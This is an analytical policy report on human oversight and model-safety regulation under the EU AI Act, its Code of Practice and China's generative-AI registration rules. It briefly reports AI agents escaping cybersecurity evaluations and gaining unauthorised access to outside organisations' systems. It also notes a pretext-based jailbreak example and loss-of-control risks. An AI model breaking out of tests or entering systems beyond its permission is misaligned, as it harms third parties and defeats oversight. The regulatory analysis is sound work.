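Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person review the system's output before a decision is made. Classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and human involvement "has no effect" on it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes the draft more narrowly, as refusing an exemption where the person cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft covers that case, but a system with a listed purpose also stays high-risk if the reviewer can overturn every output.

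Human involvement matters only as evidence for one of the exemptions in Article 6(3), for example that the software does merely preparatory work. Under the draft's narrow interpretation of that exemption, software that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but software that recommends what to do in a particular case does not. If the final version keeps this interpretation, few tools that assess individual cases will qualify, even if they do no profiling.

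Another exemption covers software that looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. Its findings may change an earlier assessment only after "proper" human review. The Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review of both the software's result and the evidence behind the original assessment. This is a useful description of real review, though it formally applies only to this exemption.

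The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

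They also deal only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which should cover oversight. Technical standards offer little help so far, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026).

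### Can anyone test whether oversight is effective?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but does not define the word. Baum and Laux argue that a supervisor must not only be in a position to intervene but also be prepared and have the capacity, information and authority to intervene well. This is hard to observe, because a supervisor who watches closely and rightly leaves a decision alone produces the same result as one who has fallen asleep, even though only the first would have stopped a bad decision. Counting overrides therefore proves little, since a low count can result from accurate software or inattentive staff.

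Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, is pessimistic about testing whether a human overseer can override a system. Bauer argues that this ability does not show in the output and weakens when the system performs well. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy for whether that person would catch an error.

Bauer proposes instead that a firm selling AI-assisted work with human backup promise to pay the client if the work fails. Under the right conditions, only firms with real backup could afford to promise enough. If a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove it only half the time, the promised payment has to be at least €200,000 to cover the client's loss on average. The firm needs enough capital to pay that amount, and a court has to be willing to enforce a payment of twice the loss.

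That last condition may not hold. Bauer's model predicts that courts in the United States and Austria would award only compensation, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional capability as an interest worth protecting in this way. The numbers in the model come from calibration rather than from data on actual contracts. The promise would also be made to the paying client, so it would do little for a loan applicant who has no contract with the firm.

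Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, examines the narrower question of whether a person could have intervened in a particular case. An ordinary log may show that the software refused a loan at 14:03:07 and sent the letter a second later, but not who had authority to reverse the refusal or whether they had a usable chance to do so. Janssen argues that a record can answer the question only if it includes this information. With it, an auditor could see that a loan officer had formal authority to override the refusal but only one second to use it.

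Janssen considers such records necessary but not sufficient because they can be false or incomplete. The planned experiment would give three expert panels the same cases with increasingly detailed records and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly. Janssen has not reported results.

The two positions are closer than they look. A company can record how much authority and time its reviewers have. Skill and attention are harder to record, but Bauer probably gives up on them too early. The bank could add 50 refusals it knows are wrong to its officers' queue. If the officers catch 30, their catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Staff who expect a test may be more alert than usual, and the Act does not require such a test or set a pass mark. Even so, a regulator would learn more from a catch rate than from a training certificate.

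### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent plans a task and carries out many small steps by itself, so there may be no single decision for a person to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She gains little from delegating if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, the agent may already have sent confidential results to a journalist.

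They propose moving part of the oversight to before the agent starts. The user sets rules, limits and values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the rules. This can fail if she writes a poor rule, the agent's developers translate it badly into technical limits, the agent doesn't comply, or she misses the problem on inspection.

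Baum and colleagues propose using advance rules to supplement intervention during use, and they consider this arguably in line with Article 14. That seems right, but advance rules alone would probably not be enough, because Article 14(4) requires that people can override the output in any particular situation and interrupt the system while it runs.

The Commission's draft guidelines would also make it hard to avoid these duties by splitting an agent into parts. They treat components as a single system if their linked actions together serve a listed purpose. A hiring agent whose separate components sort CVs, rank candidates and write to them would be high-risk as a whole, even if the sorting component could qualify for an exemption by itself.

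For such an agent, an escalation condition could prevent more harm than a stop button, which can't recall rejection emails the agent has already sent. The employer could let the agent send interview invitations freely but require a recruiter to approve each rejection, since rejections do the most harm.

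## EU: assessments of the most capable general-purpose models

A hiring agent is high-risk because of its use, but the model it runs on may also be able to write malware or give advice on making a pathogen. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. Unlike the high-risk rules, these rules already apply. Models released since 2 August 2025 must comply now, and older ones have until 2 August 2027 (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*).

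### Counting to 10^25

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

For most language models, a good estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

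6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is 20% over the threshold. With half as many parameters it would need 6 × 10^24 and stay under.

The smaller model could still cross the threshold later because, according to the Act's preamble, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the company has its 100-billion-parameter model generate 25 trillion tokens of training data, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 5 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. However, many large models use only part of the network for each token, and only the active part counts. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time could train on 20 trillion tokens with only 6 × 10^24 operations.

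The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the stricter group. The best argument is probably a comparison with competitors, because the Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company whose model barely crosses the 10^25 threshold in late 2026 may well be able to show that the model is far behind the most advanced ones.

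The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* by the Future of Life Institute. The criteria for designation include the model's size, its training data and its number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

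### Is computation a good proxy for danger?

The argument against the threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could then be matched in 2026 with 4 × 10^24. The new model could help an attacker just as much but would no longer trigger the presumption. The count also leaves out what happens after training. A model given an hour to reason and a set of hacking tools is more dangerous than the same model answering in a second. The training data matters too, since a modest model trained heavily on virology could pose a greater biological risk than a much larger one trained on novels and films.

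Defenders of the threshold can accept all of this and still want it as a first filter to decide who has to run the expensive tests, since no capability test can do that before the model exists. Computation is also hard to hide or dispute because a company has to pay for it. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models or change the threshold, so errors in either direction can be corrected.

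This is a good defence of having a threshold, but the two remedies don't work equally well. Companies above the threshold have a strong reason to contest their status. Regulators have to find models below it and build a case themselves, because the companies have no reason to draw attention to them. As training methods improve, more cases will depend on regulators doing this.

### What Article 55 requires

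Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

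The article doesn't specify which tests to run, what counts as a pass or how often to repeat them. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplies most of these details. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which was published in July 2025 and contains ten commitments.

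A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and as Marcelin notes, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

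### The framework and the decision to release

Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The framework must define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do now. The signatory must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.

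Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one through model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses again. During development it also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses itself, such as when training computation reaches a certain level.

Suppose a company tests its model on 40 simulated break-ins to a corporate network and starts its next tier at 20 successes. The model succeeds in 14, so the company keeps its existing safeguards. A rival that started the tier at 12 would have to strengthen its safeguards for the same model. The Code requires both companies to justify their thresholds but doesn't prescribe one. It also requires a safety margin. The margin matters here because, with only 40 attempts, a measured success rate of 35% is compatible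 with a true rate close to 50%, the first company's threshold.

Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures, which can include restricting, recalling or not releasing the model. The company doesn't need anyone else's consent, including that of the government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom that test some models before release. Its framework must describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects the decision, but the company can comply by stating that such input has no effect.

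The Code divides responsibility for risk within a company into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division matters because the managers who want to launch a product should not be the only people judging whether it is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division as the part of the commitment on responsibility that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist.

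### The model report

The company reports its decision to the AI Office in a model report, which describes the model, the tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement is one of the better ideas in the Code because it gives the regulator something to check later. If the company in the example writes that its conclusion depends on the model failing most simulated break-ins, a later test in which the model succeeds in 30 out of 40 would undermine that conclusion.

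The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to read or approve the report before then. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the risk landscape, but not the full test documentation, so millions of people could be using the model for three weeks before the regulator sees that documentation.

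Companies publish only a summary of the framework and the model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

### Outside evaluators and when a company can skip them

Companies must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the kinds of access described in the Code, including access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Testing those versions is useful because the public version may refuse requests that the model could carry out for somebody who got around its safeguards.

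The Code has two exceptions. One lets a company skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, and have no known design differences that would increase the risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that a company usually has enough information to make this comparison only with its own models. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product, but a new flagship model that is better at hacking than its predecessor shouldn't qualify for it on cyberattack risk.

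A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no one qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that goes ahead this way must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is harder to police because the company sets the terms of the work. A short testing window or a restrictive contract could deter good evaluators, and the search would still look genuine.

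Evaluators have no veto in either case. They contribute evidence, and the company that appointed them decides what follows from it.

### When the company has to look again

The Code combines fixed intervals with reviews after a change or an incident.

| What the company must do | When | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release | None |
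| Give the AI Office the framework or an update | Within five business days of confirming it | None |
| Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff follow it | Every 12 months after release, or earlier if there are reasonable grounds to think either has been materially undermined | None |
| Give the AI Office the first model report | By release | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report |
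| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months | The model hasn't changed in capabilities, tendencies or the tools and access it has; a more capable model will follow in less than a month; or the model counts as similarly safe or safer |
| Give the AI Office an updated model report | Within five business days of confirming it | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report |

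In addition to following the six-month rule, a company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

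This is stricter than the regime for most high-risk systems, where a provider that assessed itself has no fixed date to repeat the assessment. The exceptions are fairly reasonable, because repeating every test on an unchanged model would take up the time of scarce evaluators, and the general duty to update still applies if someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. But the company judges whether its own justification has been "materially undermined", and an update requires a full assessment, so it has a reason to decide that little has changed.

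Once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to send a first report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

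### Who signed

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

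The AI Office can still supervise companies that refused to sign the Code, but doing so is harder. It can ask a signatory for the six-month update and see whether it arrives. If a company hasn't signed, the AI Office first has to establish what the company does instead and whether that is good enough.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a company can also be fined for misleading answers or for refusing access to its model, and that a structured dialogue normally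 comes before an order. The company can use that dialogue to offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

None of these powers requires a company to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office has to find a reason to act against a model, which is usually already on sale by then. Its role resembles that of a human overseer who can stop a system but whose approval isn't needed before the system acts. The Office doesn't approve individual outputs either.

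The Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks and use its formal powers when talks are not enough. This gets information quickly from companies that cooperate, but it leaves outsiders with little information because nobody publishes what a company conceded in a meeting.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and a second set covered copyright and transparency.

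The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

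On 11 September a Commission spokesperson told journalists that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not named the companies.

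The EU seems to have imposed no fine, restriction or recall by early December. After only four months, this is not strong evidence that enforcement is failing. The regulation on how to conduct evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Staffing may be a bigger constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain found planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

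### Do the rules cover a model that escapes during testing?

The incidents exposed uncertainty about how the Act applies to unreleased models. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's merged text, excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". But the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk begin when a company starts a model's main training run and last until it retires the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

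Both sides can find support in the text. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to be meant for planned trials, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a laboratory test isn't clearly one. The exclusion helps a company less if the model was already on sale when it escaped, and most if the company never releases the model in the EU, even though the model could do the same damage there.

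The reporting rules have a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing a password and looking around a server may cause none of these. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

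The Code narrows the gap for its signatories, including OpenAI, by requiring them to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Whether OpenAI broke that commitment depends on how serious the RubyGems incident was and when the company learned that its models were involved. The AI Office has published no finding on either point.

The AI Office also does not seem to have published any assessment of how well companies follow the Code as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of external testing compares models from eight companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers, with the Code's rule, but it covers only one part of the Code and dates from November 2025, before enforcement began. The model reports would be much better evidence, and the AI Office receives them in full. If it published even a table of which reports arrived on time and which companies skipped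 outside evaluators, and on what grounds, others could begin to judge whether the companies' own release decisions can be trusted.

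## China: security assessment and registration of generative AI

In China, a company generally has to satisfy the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it opens a chatbot to the public. In the EU, a company can release a model without the AI Office's consent, although the Office can order it off the market. The Chinese regulator's main rule on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The Measures require certain providers to carry out a security assessment, which means testing the service against set criteria and reporting the results. These providers must also complete a registration (*bei'an*, roughly "putting on record").

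Registration is a form of release approval, although the Chinese word for it suggests that the company merely informs the state. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, treats registration as a licence because the authorities get access to the model and run their own tests before launch.

### Which services have to register

Both duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Rules from 2018 apply this phrase to forums, chat groups, short-video and livestreaming services, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to act together. Since 2022, recommendation algorithms with these attributes have also needed a filing and a security assessment. The 2022 regime covers video feeds and search rankings, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by three lawyers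 (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

A chatbot can give millions of people the same account of a protest, or write the posts that they then share, though it isn't an obvious fit because it talks to one person at a time. The regulator seems to read the phrase broadly. The 133 services that completed national registration in September and October 2026 include three that run on mobile phones and one companion service, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In practice, any general chatbot that the public can sign up for probably has to register.

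The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that uses a model to sort its own files doesn't have to register, and neither does a developer that keeps its most capable model in-house. Whether a service needs review depends on who can use it, not on the amount of computation or the model's measured capability.

A company that offers a service on its own model, such as a homework tutor it trained itself, needs national registration. If an app calls a model that another company has already registered, as when a travel agency connects one to its booking page, the app's maker completes a separate registration with the local branch of the regulator. Apps already online must show the model's name and registration number in a prominent place or on the product page.

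A 2024 technical document required anyone using a third party's foundation model to choose a registered one. Bit Wise reports that some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought that a company could still register a foreign model after enough further training. The 2025 national standard that followed does not include the clause.

### From self-test to launch

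The Measures are vague about what makes a service safe. The detail comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003 and issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the successor does not bind companies by itself, but according to its introduction it supports registration and testing. Some of the companies that take the tests helped to write them. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei worked on both texts, and DeepSeek worked on the second.

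The provider first assesses its own service or hires an outside agency to do so. People in the industry told Bit Wise that almost nobody hires one. Under the 2024 document, the provider marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. It can submit a report that admits failures, but it must give the reason for each one. It may also argue that a different measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether the regulator should refuse such a service.

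If the company did the assessment in-house, the report needs at least three signatures, from the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment. One executive can sign in two of these capacities. The signatures give the regulator named people to hold responsible, although all of them work for the company that wants to launch the service.

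The company applies through the local branch of the regulator. Bit Wise lists three documents to submit with the application: the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. The authorities then test the model themselves. Their tests may differ from those in the standard, and Bit Wise predicts that they will be more rigorous.

Provincial offices often ask for higher scores than the standard does, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, rather than the standard's 2,000, and to ensure their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions, rather than 95%. NetEase profits when developers worry about compliance, but its advice is consistent with the regulator treating the published figures as a minimum.

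### The pass marks

An answer passes the tests if it contains none of 31 risks, which fall into five groups. Eight concern politics and public order, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, privacy or reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive uses such as medical information.

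| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
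| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These figures are the same in both texts, but the provider applies them differently in two ways. Under the 2024 document, it drew the 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, but under the 2025 standard it draws 4,000 of each type, such as text, images and video. The 2025 standard also combines two software checks of the answers that the 2024 document required separately, one using keywords and one using a classification model (a program trained to sort content into categories).

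A provider must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider can't use the source.

The answer test draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the refusal tests draw on two banks of at least 500 each. The provider should renew the 2,000-question bank and the bank of forbidden questions at least monthly. A separate library of at least 10,000 keywords needs weekly updates. Monthly renewal is frequent for safety testing, and Bit Wise attributes this to changes in censorship directives.

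In the 2024 document, the pass marks are requirements, but the bank sizes and renewal intervals are recommendations, and missing a recommendation does not change the overall conclusion. The 2025 standard lists only the 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on sources among its main requirements, with the other figures in an appendix of reference methods.

People have to approve individual items only when workers label data to teach the model what is unsafe, long before anyone uses the service. At least one reviewer must approve each label, and nobody may both label and review within the same task. The 2024 document also told companies to give these workers "adequate and reasonable time", which the 2025 standard no longer mentions. A running service needs monitoring staff in proportion to its size, but nobody has to approve individual answers.

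### What a score of 90% proves

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 1.9 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88.1% to 91.9%. A model with a true rate of 88% would still reach the pass mark about 3% of the time. Neither text limits the number of attempts, so a company that drew ten fresh samples would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once with this model.

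Rare failures are a bigger problem. If the model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 questions is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. It would take about 30,000 questions to raise that chance to 95%. A service that answers ten million questions a day would meanwhile produce about 1,000 such failures daily. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

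A pass is also weak evidence about any single risk, because the 90% threshold applies to all the questions together. The standard requires only 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point and could still pass.

The calculations assume, optimistically, that the question bank represents what people will ask. The provider writes the questions, and the 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The standard does not require the provider to keep the final test questions out of training, so a high score could mean that the model has learned those particular questions. The monthly renewal reduces this risk, and the regulator's own questions probably reduce it more.

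On the other hand, a service whose model has a 90% pass rate should give users unacceptable answers less than one time in ten in ordinary use. Many of the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the test uses the model's raw output, before the service's filters have removed anything.

The checks on training data have a similar weakness. In a collection of one billion documents, a 96% pass rate allows 40 million bad ones. The software check covers far more of the collection (100 million documents), but it finds only what the filters can recognise. That may be why its pass mark is two percentage points higher.

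### Risks the tests leave out

The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possibility that it could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard drops the passage. A company could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or under "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to. A model can therefore pass without anyone measuring whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always examine that risk.

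Bit Wise, which is based on the May 2024 draft of the standard, also points out that the tests do not require red teaming (adversarial testing). A model might refuse a question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer it when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The final standard kept the question-and-answer format. Bit Wise adds that Chinese chatbots on the market resist such simple tricks, partly because services usually close a chat after a refusal. The standard requires providers to watch for malicious inputs and regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), but it does not specify how many they should be able to catch.

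The pass rate also covers only what a model writes. An AI agent could delete a customer's files or spend their money even if every sentence it produced was acceptable. This limitation mattered less in early 2024, when most of these services were chatbots.

### How many services have registered, and how quickly

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national registration and 435 apps had registered locally by the end of 2025. The regulator has since published figures every two months. The February totals below are the December totals plus the numbers in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The August totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

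| Date | National registrations | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed national registration, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Local registrations grew faster, with 520 compared with 330 over the same periods, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models. These are cumulative totals, so they don't show how many of the services are still running. The notice for September and October doesn't give the number of refusals or withdrawn applications, so nobody outside the regulator can tell what share of applicants it turns away.

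The average time to register in Beijing has fallen to two months since officials began guiding companies one to one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 registered models at the end of February 2026, over a quarter of the national total. Companies elsewhere may wait longer. Two months is short compared with approval for a drug or medical device, but it is long for a chatbot because the developer may have a better model ready by then. The guidance presumably also tells companies what the regulator wants to see, which improves applications but may also lead companies to train models to pass the assessment.

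### What happens when a service changes

The Interim Measures require providers to update their registration when the details change and to cancel it when the service ends. The 2018 rules call for a new security assessment when a provider adds relevant functions, when new technology or a large increase in users substantially changes the service's influence on the public, or when harmful content spreads in a way that shows the existing safeguards don't work. A registered service does not have to repeat the whole process by a fixed date.

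The 2025 standard requires an in-house safety assessment of the model itself after "important" updates and upgrades, but does not define "important". The company must keep a record of the assessment, but the standard does not require it to send the record to the regulator or wait for an answer before releasing the new version to customers.

The regulator's figures suggest that few updates lead to a changed registration. In September and October 2026 it reported 133 new services and one change to an existing entry. The list already had 1,112 services, and most developers update their models several times a year. Some developers may register a new version as a new service, and many updates are small. Even so, with so few changes recorded, most services probably differ somewhat from the version that the regulator tested.

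Under a draft standard from 2026, AI applications would be graded and reassessed as they change. Grading would address a weakness in the current system, in which a recipe assistant and a service that gives medical information face the same 1,000-question test. The only added demand on sensitive services is a general one, that their safeguards suit the risk. If higher grades brought harder tests, a company that added medical advice to its recipe assistant would have a clear reason to test it again. The effect would depend heavily on who assigns the grade, since a company that grades its own product has a reason to choose a low one.

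### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The regulator enforces the rules mainly through campaigns. It reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, whose targets included products that had skipped registration. In July 2026 it announced results from the first phase of a new campaign against the misuse of AI applications. It had dealt with over 14,000 products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The digest's February issue also records a crackdown on false content that carried no AI label.

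The 2026 campaign counted nearly nine times as many products as the two registers listed at the end of June, when they held roughly 1,590 services and apps. Either a large market operates without registration, or the campaign included many small products that broke other rules. The totals don't distinguish between companies that never registered, companies that forgot a label and companies whose chatbots produced illegal content. The fourfold increase over 2025 could reflect more violations, more inspectors or a broader definition of a product.

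Enforcement before launch is harder to judge. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing training data and protecting copyright are difficult to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can use forbidden data and hide that they did. The regulator can test a model by asking it questions, but it can't easily tell from the answers which websites the model was trained on. In the introduction to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

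### Does registration improve safety or control content?

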